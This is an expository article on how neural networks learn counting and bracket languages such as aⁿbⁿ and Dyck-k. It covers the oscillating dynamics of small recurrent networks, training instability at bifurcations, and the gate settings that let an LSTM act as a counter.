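# Neural networks trained to count and balance brackets, from recurrent networks to transformers

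## Counting tasks, bracket tasks and what it means to learn them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Since the early 1990s, researchers have trained neural networks on two families of small artificial problems: counting symbols and matching brackets. The problems have little practical interest, since a few lines of ordinary code solve them. Researchers use them because they know the correct algorithm exactly and can check whether a network has found it. They cannot do this for a task such as translating a novel, because nobody can write down the correct algorithm.

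The vocabulary comes from formal language theory, which Noam Chomsky put into its modern form in the 1950s. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and a language is any set of strings. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, stress that meaning plays no part in these definitions. A machine recognizes a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every string outside it. Without the second condition, a machine that accepts every string would count as recognizing the language of balanced brackets.

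### The languages

The simplest counting language is aⁿbⁿ, the set of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds an equal number of c's, as in aabbcc.

Dyck-1 is the set of correctly balanced strings over one type of bracket, such as "(()())". Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, express the test for membership through a running sum that goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing one. A string is balanced exactly when the sum ends at zero (equal totals) and never falls below zero on the way. At every point in a balanced string, the sum equals the depth, the number of brackets opened and not yet closed. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but its sum runs 1, 0, −1, 0, and the −1 marks a closing bracket with nothing to close.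 The sum for "(()" runs 1, 2, 1, so it never goes negative, but it ends at 1 because one bracket stays open.

With more than one type of bracket, the order in which brackets close matters. Dyck-k is the set of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket, where each closing bracket must match the latest unclosed opening one. So "([])" belongs to Dyck-2 and "([)]" does not. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dyck-(k,m), which allows no more than m brackets to be open at once. The limit was motivated by human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep.

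The last language relaxes the nesting rule. Shuffling two strings means interleaving them in any way that keeps the order of symbols within each, so ab and cd give abcd, acbd, cabd and three others. In a shuffle of two Dyck-1 languages, one over round brackets and one over square, each type must balance by itself, but the two types may cross. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) gives "([)]" as a member.

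| Language | A member | Not a member | Memory that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | aaabbb | aaabb | one counter |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | aabbcc | aabbc | two counters |
| Dyck-1 | (()()) |)( | one counter |
| Dyck-2 | ([]) | ([)] | a stack |
| Dyck-(2,3) | ([()]) | (((()))) | a fixed number of states |
| Shuffle of two Dyck-1 | ([)] | (][) | two counters |

### States, counters and stacks

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of internal states and no other memory. It starts in one state, changes state according to fixed rules as it reads each symbol, and accepts the input if it ends in a state marked as accepting.

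No such machine recognizes aⁿbⁿ for all n. Suppose one did and had 100 states. If it is run from its start state on each of the strings a, aa, aaa, and so on up to 101 a's, there are more strings than states, so two of them, say 40 a's and 73 a's, must leave it in the same state. From there, it processes whatever follows identically. If 40 b's follow, it must accept both strings or reject both, although only the first has the form aⁿbⁿ. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

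The argument depends on strings having no maximum length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, point out that a maximum length makes every language finite, so a machine with enough states can simply list the members. If nesting depth is limited, a finite number of states is also enough, even when length is not limited. For Dyck-(2,3), the machine needs to store only the sequence of currently open brackets, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 such sequences of length three or less.

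A counter is a memory that holds one whole number and can add one, subtract one and test for zero. As Merrill (2021) explains in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, a finite-state machine with one counter can recognize aⁿbⁿ by adding one for each a, subtracting one for each b, and accepting if the counter ends at zero. The finite states reject any a that follows a b. Dyck-1 needs the same counter, plus a rule that rejects the string if a closing bracket arrives while the counter is at zero. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, one counter compares the a's with the b's and another compares the b's with the c's.

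One counter per bracket type is not enough to recognize Dyck-2, as the string "([)]" shows. Suppose a machine has one counter for round brackets and one for square brackets. As it reads the string, the round counter runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square counter runs 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither drops below zero and both end at zero, so the machine accepts. This is correct for the shuffle language, and *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) notes that k counters recognize the shuffle of k Dyck-1 languages. It is wrong for Dyck-2, which also depends on the order in which the brackets opened, because the counters record only how many of each type are open.

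However a machine updates its counters, it cannot balance two types of brackets at every length, because, as Merrill argues, its memory has too few possible states. A run of 20 opening brackets of two types can take 2²⁰ forms, about a million, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so the memory needs a separate state for each form. Two counters that each hold a number between −20 and 20 have only 1,681 joint settings. The machine's finite states multiply that number by a constant, and extra counters raise the power, but the total still grows as a polynomial in the length, while the number of states required doubles with every bracket. This limit holds for machines that take one step per symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, note that two counters with unlimited time can carry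 out any computation.

A stack is a memory that holds a list of symbols and allows adding or removing them only at the top. For Dyck-2, the machine adds each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket, it checks that the top symbol matches and removes it. On "([)]" it fails at the third symbol, because the top of the stack is "[" and the input is ")". A single stack is not enough for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, because checking the b's against the a's empties the stack and leaves nothing to compare with the c's.

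These facts don't quite fit the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them. The lowest level, the regular languages, contains whatever a finite-state machine can recognize, including Dyck-(k,m). Next come the context-free languages, such as aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-k, which need a stack. Above them are the context-sensitive languages, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which need a freely readable work tape about as long as the input. Counters can handle aⁿbⁿcⁿ but not Dyck-2, which is one level lower, so aⁿbⁿcⁿ may well be easier for a network that counts.

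### How a network reads a string

A neural network works on numbers, so each symbol first becomes a short list of numbers. For example, *a* might become (1, 0) and *b* might become (0, 1). How the network processes these lists depends on its design.

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden activations, one for each hidden unit, and after every symbol it computes a new list from the old list and the symbol. In the plainest version, the simple recurrent network, the rule is

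hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden activations, and W, U and b are the weights. The function σ squashes each result into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. The network uses the same weights at every step. Anything it retains about earlier symbols must be in h, so if it counts, some quantity in h must rise and then fall. Two hidden units are enough for aⁿbⁿ.

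A transformer has no running memory of this kind. It processes all positions in parallel. Each position starts as a list of numbers that combines its symbol with its place in the string, then passes through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from across the string, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. In transformers that predict text, a mask restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions. A transformer has to recover the count from these averages because it cannot update a running total one bracket at a time.

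In both designs a final calculation turns the last list of numbers into an answer, usually a probability.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes some training strings, and a formula called the loss summarizes its errors as one number. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. A procedure called gradient descent uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It changes all the weights accordingly and repeats, often many thousands of times. Its only criterion is a low loss on the training strings, whether or not the network counts. It also doesn't reliably find the best solution the network's design allows. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) presents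 a hand-built network that accepts aⁿbⁿ exactly but that training with the usual objectives would not find.

### Setting the task and keeping score

Most experiments use next-symbol prediction. The network reads a correct string from left to right and predicts the next symbol at each point, with a special end marker as one of the options. In one variant, the training data supply only the symbol that actually followed. In another, which Suzgun and colleagues used, they supply the full set of symbols that could legally follow, which is much more information. After "([", that set includes "]" but not ")" for Dyck-2, and both for the shuffle. Suzgun and colleagues counted a string as accepted only if the network predicted every set correctly.

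The alternative is accept/reject classification, in which the network reads the whole string and then classifies it once. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) argue for this method because the theorems about counters and stacks concern recognition, and prediction is only informally similar. However, each string provides only one bit of training signal, and the training set must include incorrect strings. Random ones are mostly so unlike the correct ones that a network can reject them without counting. Butoi and colleagues therefore made about half of their incorrect strings by inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols in correct ones. On Dyck-(2,3), their transformer still did worst on incorrect strings one or two edits away from a correct one, even though the training data was heavily weighted towards such strings.

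A network can score well at predicting the next symbol without learning to count. In the web note *Recurrent network learning AnBn*, Zuidema recalls training a simple recurrent network on aⁿbⁿ for a student paper in 1999, with n between 3 and 13. The results looked acceptable at first glance, but the network had learned to repeat its input, predicting a after a and b after b, which is correct about 85% of the time. In a continuous stream of such strings, copying fails only where a's change to b's and where one string ends and the next begins. At n = 8, that makes two errors in 16 symbols. Predicting where a string ends is the only step that requires counting, and copying always gets it wrong.

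One remedy is to score only the predictable steps. In aⁿbⁿ, the position of the first b can't be predicted, but every symbol after it can. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, show that a network can still score highly on these steps without learning to count. A network that predicts b forever is wrong only on the end marker, so it scores 99.9% at n = 1,000. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with added memory cells, on 100 strings with n no higher than 20, and tested it on the next 10,000 lengths. With a pass mark of 99.5%, it passed throughout. With a pass mark of 100%, it failed even on a test set the size of its training set.

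Published figures are hard to compare for the same reason. Lan and colleagues tabulate earlier results on aⁿbⁿ, where the longest success was n = 60 in one paper, 256 in another and 1,000 in a third, each under a different scoring rule. The strictest standard in use comes from *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), which reserves the term "golden" for a network whose whole output distribution matches the true one. If the string generator continues with another *a* 70% of the time, a golden network must assign a probability of 0.7 to *a* at each of those steps; ranking *a* as the most likely symbol is not enough.

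### Tables, approximations and rules

A network that gets every training string right may have stored a table of the training cases. For aⁿbⁿ with n from 0 to 10, such a table would amount to a finite-state machine with 22 states that accepts exactly those 11 strings (Wiles, Blair and Bodén, *Representation Beyond Finite States*).

A network may instead have learned an approximation that works over a limited range of lengths. Imagine a network that adds 1 for each a, subtracts 0.99 for each b, and treats anything below 0.5 as zero. After n a's and n b's, its total is 0.01n, so it classifies every string correctly up to n = 49 and fails at n = 50. Or a network may have learned the rule itself, which is correct at every length.

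The training data alone cannot determine which rule a network learns. Butoi and colleagues observe that any finite set of strings can be extended to longer strings in infinitely many valid ways, and that the one a network adopts reflects its design and training. Many experiments therefore test length generalization, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Butoi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. They ran each experiment twice, selecting the trained models once on short strings and once on strings of up to 80 symbols, because a network chosen partly for its success on longer inputs is not evidence of how it would generalize without that selection.

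Testing on longer strings quickly exposes a table, but exposes an approximation only if the strings are long enough. The imaginary network above would have passed a test that stopped at n = 49. Tests also need to include incorrect strings. Fitch and Friederici, writing about experiments on people and birds, point out that a subject who accepts any run of a's followed by any run of b's will pass every test of longer aⁿbⁿ strings, and that only mismatched strings such as aaabb reveal the mistake.

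Bracket tasks need to test depth separately from length. The string "()()()…" can run to a thousand symbols and never get deeper than 1, so success on it doesn't show that a counter works at depth 30. Suzgun and colleagues therefore tested on strings both longer and deeper than those in training.

They also plotted the contents of the LSTM's memory cells against the true depth of each bracket type and found that the curves moved together, which is far better evidence of counting than a score. Inspection can also show which of several correct methods a system uses. A system can recognize aⁿbⁿ by tallying and comparing, by pairing each b with the latest unmatched a, or by pairing the first b with the first a, and all of these give identical answers. But a curve that tracks depth closely up to 50 could still be drifting by one part in a hundred.

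Only a proof can show that a network is correct at every length. Lan and colleagues tested a very small network, with a single hidden unit, on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 35,000 without an error and stopped because the runs were taking too long. They did not claim that it was correct for all n. Proving that would require reasoning from the weights, which is feasible for a network of that size but rarely for a large one. Even then, the proof would apply to an idealized network, because a real computer stores each number with limited precision and so has a finite number of states. Wiles and colleagues reply that the same is true of every digital computer, and that people still find it more useful to describe a computer in terms of the unlimited machine it imitates and to treat running out of memory as a limit on performance.

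## A recurrent network with two hidden units learns aⁿbⁿ

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained simple recurrent networks on aⁿbⁿ and then worked out how the successful ones kept count. Each network had one input unit and one output unit for each letter, and only two hidden units. Its whole memory of the string so far was a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, which Wiles and Elman could plot as a point in a square.

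### Twenty networks, three million symbols

The training set held 356 strings (2,298 symbols), with n from 1 to 11. Short strings were the most common, with 129 copies of ab and only 7 strings with n = 11. Twenty networks, each with different random starting weights, read these strings one after another and predicted the next symbol. A network got a string right if it predicted b after every b except the last, and then predicted a, the first symbol of the next string. Wiles and Elman trained the networks with backpropagation through time, a form of gradient descent that traces each error back through the network's recent steps, in this case eight. They then tested the networks on every n from 1 to 30.

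After 1 million input symbols, nine networks were correct up to n = 7, and one reached n = 11. The others had learned only to copy their input, a shortcut that Zuidema's network also learned in 1999. After 2 million symbols, four networks reached n = 12 and one reached n = 18. After 3 million, no network was correct beyond n = 11. Every network that had generalized earlier had lost its solution, and many had gone back to copying. Further groups of 20 networks gave similar results, again with a network that reached about n = 18.

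These figures come from the paper's method and results sections. The abstract puts the longest training strings at n = 12, and the discussion mentions generalization to n = 21. Wiles and Elman also extended the range to n = 85 by adjusting the recurrent weights by hand, which shows that two hidden units can count much further than they learned to in training.

### An oscillator instead of a counter

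When Wiles and Elman plotted the network that reached n = 18, they saw the activations of both hidden units swing up and down. They had expected one unit to work as a counter whose activation rose steadily with each a.

A single hidden unit is enough to show where the swinging comes from. While the input stays the same, as it does during a run of a's, the unit's next value depends only on its current value x:

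next x = σ(wx + c)

Here w is the weight from the unit to itself, and c combines the bias with the constant input. A fixed point is a value that this rule leaves unchanged. If w = −3 and c = 1.5, the fixed point is 0.5. Starting from 0.9, the unit takes the values 0.23, 0.69, 0.36 and 0.60. The values alternate around 0.5 because w is negative, and each is closer to 0.5 than the last, so 0.5 is an attracting point. If w = −6 and c = 3, the fixed point is still 0.5, but starting from 0.51, the unit takes the values 0.485, 0.522, 0.466 and 0.550. The values still alternate, but each is further from 0.5 than the last, so 0.5 is now a repelling point.

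The trained network uses both kinds of motion, one for each symbol. Wiles and colleagues plot a network of this type as it reads eight a's and eight b's. During the a's, the state hops back and forth around an attracting point at (0.44, 0.03), getting closer with every a. The first b moves the state across the square to near a repelling point at (0.05, 0.41). If the state was very close to the attracting point, it arrives very close to the repelling one. Each further b moves it farther from the repelling point. A line through the square, set by the output weights, separates the states where the network predicts b from those where it predicts a. The eighth b carries the state across that line, so the network correctly predicts an a, the start of a new string.

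Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. They did not consider it a true counter, because they saw no way to read the exact count from the network's state. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), however, in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, described the network as building counters in the space of its hidden activations.

### Why the two rates must nearly cancel

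In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles describe an idealized counter that uses a single number. It starts at 0, halves its distance to 1 for each a, and doubles that distance for each b. On aaabbb it takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Each doubling undoes one halving, so the counter returns to 0 exactly when the number of b's equals the number of a's.

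A trained network doesn't follow such a rule exactly, but it comes close to doing so near a fixed point. Each step multiplies the state's displacement from the fixed point by a nearly constant factor, called an eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is negative, the state switches sides of the fixed point at every step. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is between −1 and 1, and grows otherwise. In two dimensions a fixed point has two eigenvalues, each with its own direction, and the network here uses the larger one to count.

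*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (Rodriguez, 1995) measured these factors in four networks with two hidden units, one of which Wiles had trained. The last column is the product of the two factors.

| Longest n correct | Factor per a | Factor per b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

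The two better networks both oscillate, and in both the product is close to 1. To see why it has to be, call the factor for each a r and the factor for each b s. After n a's, the displacement is its starting value times rⁿ. After n b's as well, it is

C × (rs)ⁿ

where C is a constant that covers the starting displacement and the jump between the two fixed points. The output line stays in one place, so the final displacement must be about the same size for every n. That is only possible if rs is close to 1, which means that s is close to 1/r. If rs were 0.9, the final displacement at n = 20 would be only 12% of C, and the network would still be predicting b's after the string had ended.

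The same arithmetic shows how little the state differs between long strings. In the network that reached n = 16, sixteen a's shrink the displacement to 0.7095¹⁶, or about 0.0041 of its starting size. After fifteen a's it is 0.0058, on the other side of the attracting point. The sixteenth a therefore moves the state by about one hundredth of the original displacement, and that movement has to produce one extra b. The network that stopped at n = 8 shrinks its displacement faster, to about 0.0008 after eight a's, and has no repelling point to enlarge it again. Rodriguez measured the factor of 0.832 where the state moved most slowly. Because this factor is below 1, small differences there keep shrinking during the b's. At n = 9 this network predicted the end of the string one b too early.

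Matching rates aren't enough if the first b puts the state in the wrong place, so Rodriguez added a second condition. The repelling point for the b's pushes the state away along one line and pulls it in along another, and the attracting point for the a's must lie on the second line. The first b then moves the state quickly across the square, leaving only the displacement from the repelling point that records the count.

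In *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, Bodén and Blair (2003) checked both conditions on 60 oscillating networks of a slightly different design, in which the input multiplies the previous state instead of adding to it. The factors averaged −0.68 and −1.42, and their product averaged 0.96. The attracting point lay on the required line to within two decimal places. These networks had trained on strings up to n = 10. After some further training, the oscillating ones reached n = 18.9 on average and 29 at best.

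Oscillation also gives a network more room for error. After n a's and n b's, the state has changed sides an even number of times, so the last b always leaves it on the side where the output line lies. One b earlier, it is on the opposite side and can't cross the line. The nearest possible error comes two b's early, when the displacement is smaller by a factor of s². For the network that reached n = 16, this margin is about 2.1, and the final displacement drifts by about 3% with each increase in n. If the eigenvalues described the network exactly, it could handle about 24 lengths before the drift exceeded the margin. A network with the same rates that stayed on one side would have a margin of 1.455 and could handle about 12. These are rough upper limits, because the network is nonlinear away from its fixed points and its output line may not be in the best place.

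Despite the oscillations, the mechanism resembles a counter if we track the logarithm of the displacement, because multiplication then becomes addition. Each a lowers the logarithm by 0.343 and each b raises it by 0.375, whereas an exact counter would use the same amount for both. The imaginary network in the previous section, which added 1 and subtracted 0.99, had the same defect, but the mismatch here is larger.

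### Why training keeps losing the solution

The networks that stopped counting correctly after 3 million symbols were typical. Tonkes, Blair and Wiles report in *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning* that only 13 of 100 networks trained by gradient descent ever handled every string up to n = 12 correctly. They tested each network after every one of its 10,000 training strings, and even the most consistent network passed only 20 of those tests.

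Bodén, Wiles and colleagues, in *Learning to predict a context-free language*, traced the trouble to a bifurcation, where a small change in the weights changes the kind of behaviour a system shows. For a single hidden unit with a negative self-weight w, the fixed point stops attracting and starts repelling when its eigenvalue falls below −1. The eigenvalue equals wx(1 − x), where x is the fixed point. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, a single unit can have an oscillating repelling point only if w is below −4. Training starts from small random weights, so at least one unit has to cross the bifurcation before the network can count in this way.

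After crossing the boundary, the network has to stay close to it. An eigenvalue near −1 shrinks the displacement slowly and leaves room for more a's, but a slightly larger change in the weights would turn the attracting point into a repelling one. The unit that handles the b's needs to be just past the boundary, on the repelling side. Bodén and colleagues collected about 200 successful networks and found this arrangement in nearly all of them, apart from some outliers in which the two units depended more on each other. All of the networks oscillated, and they fell into eight groups that were mirror images and rotations of the same solution.

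Gradient descent works poorly in this region because the size of each weight change depends on how steeply the error rises or falls. Bodén and colleagues took a successful network, varied the weights of one hidden unit, and calculated the gradient at each setting. Near the border, the gradient was steep, and its size and direction changed greatly over short distances. In training runs, the weights first moved smoothly towards the good region, then fluctuated as they approached the border, and finally jumped out of the region. The fluctuations did not correlate with differences in string length, so they were not simply a reaction to a long string following a short one.

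Success also depended on how many steps back training traced the errors. Networks rarely succeeded with five steps or fewer. With the best settings, which traced errors back about as many steps as there were a's in the longest strings, about 60% of networks found a solution at some point, compared with about 20% on average.

The bifurcation can't be the only cause. In one experiment, Tonkes and colleagues copied all the weights into and between the hidden units from a successful network and froze them, so training could change only the output line and no bifurcation was possible. One network found a solution after 70 strings, but none passed more than 44 of its 10,000 tests. Tonkes and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which short strings are so common that they pull the output line towards the repelling point, where it cuts off the long strings. The effects of freezing other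 weights are hard to predict. When the output weights and each hidden unit's self-weight were frozen, 96% of networks succeeded, but none did when the connections between the two hidden units were frozen as well.

More recent work on other tasks supports part of the bifurcation account. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) reports that gradients become unstable when a network's behaviour changes abruptly, but that these changes eventually help training by giving the network new abilities. This fits aⁿbⁿ, where the network can't acquire a repelling point without such a change. According to *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), a single bifurcation can also sharply improve performance on one objective while worsening it on a competing one.

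Hill climbing does not use gradients. Tonkes and colleagues' version adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the new network only if it gets a longer unbroken series of strings right, starting from n = 1, or if it matches the old network's range and makes a smaller error on the next string. Training therefore can't lose a length that the network already handles correctly. Of 50 runs, 18 reached n = 12 within 100,000 steps, and the best network in the study reached n = 53. Wiles and colleagues describe one run in which a single change took a network from n = 42 to n = 49.

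The procedure selects networks for their success on longer strings, so the jump is better evidence of generalization than the final figure. At n = 42, the procedure was checking only the error on n = 43, but the change that corrected that error also corrected the errors on the next six strings. A change that brought the product of the two rates closer to 1 would explain this, because it would help at many lengths.

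In 11 of the 18 successful hill-climbing runs, the hidden units moved steadily in one direction instead of oscillating. Gradient descent rarely produces networks of this kind that generalize, but one found by hill climbing went from n = 33 to n = 45 in a single step. A network of this size can therefore count without oscillating, although gradient descent usually finds solutions that oscillate.

### A third symbol, and brackets that close early

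The same mechanism can handle aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counters. Wiles and colleagues describe a network with two hidden units and multiplicative connections that learned the task by gradient descent. During the a's, its state moves toward an attracting point with a factor of −0.725. During the b's, the state moves outwards in one direction with a factor of −1.42, which reverses the effect of the a's and lets the network predict when the first c will come. At the same time, it moves inwards in another direction with a factor of −0.762, which records how many b's have passed. The c's reverse this second contraction with a factor of −1.34. Each contraction factor multiplied by the expansion factor that reverses it is within about 3% of 1.

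Simple recurrent networks, whose units only add their weighted inputs, did not learn this task by gradient descent. Chalup and Blair (2003), in *Incremental training of first order recurrent neural networks*, succeeded with hill climbing, three hidden units, and extra connections from the input directly to the output. When training began with short strings and gradually added longer ones, 23 of 40 runs learned to handle sequences of strings up to n = 8, compared with only 10 when training began with the full range. Few networks could handle longer strings, and those that did managed only two or three more lengths, and only for some orderings of the strings.

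Chalup and Blair also found instability in their networks, which repeatedly gained and lost the ability to handle longer strings or new orderings. They plotted the hidden activations of more than 2,000 networks from 40 runs and found that the general pattern of movement almost never changed once a run had found its first solution. They concluded that bifurcations did not cause the instability. Small errors in matching the rates could cause it without changing the kind of motion.

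In Dyck-1, a closing bracket can come before the last opening one, so the network has to switch from counting down to counting up without losing the count. Brackets can be written in the same alphabet, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. In Rodriguez's 1995 report, the network that reached n = 16 correctly predicted the end of aabaabbb, which is "(()(()))", although it had never trained on a string of this kind. Bodén and Blair trained 300 networks on balanced brackets from random weights, and none succeeded. When they started from 20 oscillating networks that had already learned aⁿbⁿ, six learned to predict the end of all 20 strings in a test set. These six networks met one more geometric condition, a mirror image of Rodriguez's second one, which lets the network carry the count from the b's back to the a's.

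Rodriguez and Wiles trained networks to hold one count while making another. Their strings had the form aⁿbᵐBᵐAⁿ, where each capital letter closes the matching small one. No network learned the whole training set, and the best one, with five hidden units, made mistakes on 28 of its 68 strings. However, it correctly processed nine a's followed by nine b's and their matching capitals, although no training string with nine a's had more than three b's. It kept the number of a's as a slight shift in the path that its state took through the b's, rather than in a separate place, and the shift was still there when the A's began. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, found similar behaviour on a wider range of languages and described the networks as sets of "interdependent counters".

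### Does the network have the language?

A mechanism that stores a count as an ever smaller displacement depends on precision. In the network that reached n = 16, any error present when the b's begin grows about 400-fold over sixteen b's, so an error of 0.001 becomes 0.4, nearly half the width of the square. Each extra decimal digit of precision lets the network count only about seven more a's. In *Watching the Transients*, Rodriguez and Elman (1999) therefore call such a network a "limited counter" and list the loss of information near attracting points among the properties that matter for the task.

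Casey and, separately, Maass and Orponen proved that recurrent networks with noisy units can't reliably recognize any language beyond the regular ones, as Wiles and colleagues acknowledge. On this view, a trained network is a finite-state machine, so it can't have learned a context-free language. Chalup and Blair take a similar position based on training results, describing the networks in this line of work as having learned only finite subsets of the infinite languages because they generalize just a few steps beyond their training data.

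Wiles and colleagues answer with Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker manages in practice. People lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, but linguists still describe their knowledge with rules that have no depth limit and attribute the failures to memory and attention. Wiles and colleagues propose to treat noise in a network the same way. They also argue that the finite-state description misses what is interesting about the network. A machine with 100 states could reproduce the behaviour of the network that reached n = 49, but it would not explain why a network that had reached n = 42 should suddenly manage seven more lengths. A description using four eigenvectors with matching rates is shorter and explains the jump.

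The argument from simplicity successfully rules out the idea that these networks store a table of strings. The comparison with human competence is less convincing, because most of the trained networks are limited by something other than noise. Even with unlimited precision and no noise, the two rates of the network that reached n = 16 would multiply to 1.03 instead of 1, so its count would still drift. On very long strings, it would predict roughly eleven b's for every twelve a's. If competence is what remains without noise and memory limits, this network is competent in a slightly different language from aⁿbⁿ.

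In 1997, Hölldobler, Kalinke and Lehmann designed by hand a network of this general kind that implements the exact rule. It uses a linear version of the same oscillating mechanism and, with unlimited precision, predicts aⁿbⁿ correctly at every length. Training puts little pressure on a network to learn the exact rule. By the same estimate that gave the limit of 24 lengths, an oscillating network with a factor of −1.455 per b could get every string up to n = 11 right with a product anywhere between about 0.93 and 1.08, if its output line were suitably placed.

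## The LSTM learns to use a memory cell as a counter

The activations of a network with two hidden units had to stay between 0 and 1, so it could represent a higher count only as a smaller displacement from a fixed point. The LSTM adds memory cells whose contents have no fixed range, so a cell can hold the count directly, as a number that rises by the same amount for every a and falls by the same amount for every b.

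*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the memory cell to solve a different problem. In a simple recurrent network, the error signal used for training usually shrinks at every step back in time, so the network learns little from events far in the past. A memory cell carries its contents forward multiplied by 1, which lets the error signal pass back through it without shrinking. Networks with such cells learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. The design also suits counting, because a counter has to carry its old value forward unchanged.

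### Gate settings that make a counter

In the version now in common use, each cell c has three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step:

fₜ = σ(W₁hₜ₋₁ + U₁xₜ + b₁)

iₜ = σ(W₂hₜ₋₁ + U₂xₜ + b₂)

oₜ = σ(W₃hₜ₋₁ + U₃xₜ + b₃)

The network also computes a candidate value, using tanh, a squashing function with a range of −1 to 1:

c̃ₜ = tanh(W₄hₜ₋₁ + U₄xₜ + b₄)

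The new cell contents and the new hidden activation are then

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of its old contents the cell keeps, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate value it adds, and the output gate o sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. Weiss and colleagues, in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, gave the settings that turn a cell into a counter.

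| Operation | f | i | c̃ | New contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 1 | 1 | 1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract one | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Keep the count | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

For aⁿbⁿ, the network can hold f and i at 1 and set c̃ to 1 for each a and −1 for each b. On aaabbb, the cell then holds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The function σ never reaches 0 or 1, but it flattens out close to them. An input of 10 gives 0.99995, and any larger input gives a value even closer to 1, so the weights have to be large but don't have to be exact. Weiss and colleagues argue that this makes the settings relatively easy to reach and maintain. By contrast, nothing in the design of the oscillating networks favoured a pair of rates that multiply to 1. If the LSTM's weights are too small, the cell gradually loses its count. An input of 5 gives a forget gate of only 0.993, and multiplying the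 cell's contents by 0.993 at every step removes about half of them in 100 steps.

The gates and the output receive h rather than the count itself, and tanh flattens large values: tanh(0) is 0, tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(4) is 0.999. An empty counter is therefore easy to distinguish from one that holds 1, but 3 is hard to distinguish from 4. That is enough to test for zero. The flattening was also useful in the experiments of *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), where the hidden activation soon saturated as the count grew, and this kept the gates stable and the updates to the cell consistent. A gate receives almost the same input whether the count is 5 or 500, so the size of the step hardly depends on the count. Some LSTMs also have peephole connections, which feed the contents of the cell straight to the gates.

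Counting is close to the most an LSTM can do. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves that LSTMs, in the limit where their gates saturate fully, recognize only languages that a finite-state machine with counters can recognize.

### Why a weighted average cannot count without limit

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler design from 2014 that has gates but no separate memory cell. Many practitioners treated it as nearly equivalent to the LSTM. Its update is

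zₜ = σ(W₁hₜ₋₁ + U₁xₜ + b₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂hₜ₋₁ + U₂xₜ + b₂)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W₃(rₜhₜ₋₁) + U₃xₜ + b₃)

hₜ = zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)h̃ₜ

The last line is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, with weights that sum to 1. The candidate lies between −1 and 1, so if h starts at 0, averaging keeps it in that range. The LSTM avoids this limit because f and i are separate and can both be 1 at once.

Weiss and colleagues conclude that a GRU cannot count without limit at fixed precision, because its state values stay between −1 and 1. If the computer stores each number to a fixed number of decimal places, only finitely many values fit in that range, and the GRU is a finite-state machine. An LSTM on a real computer also runs out of values, since adding 1 no longer changes a standard 32-bit floating-point number once it reaches about 16.8 million. The proof alone doesn't explain why trained GRUs fail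 on the strings they do, because there are about two billion 32-bit numbers between −1 and 1, far more than a GRU would need for those strings.

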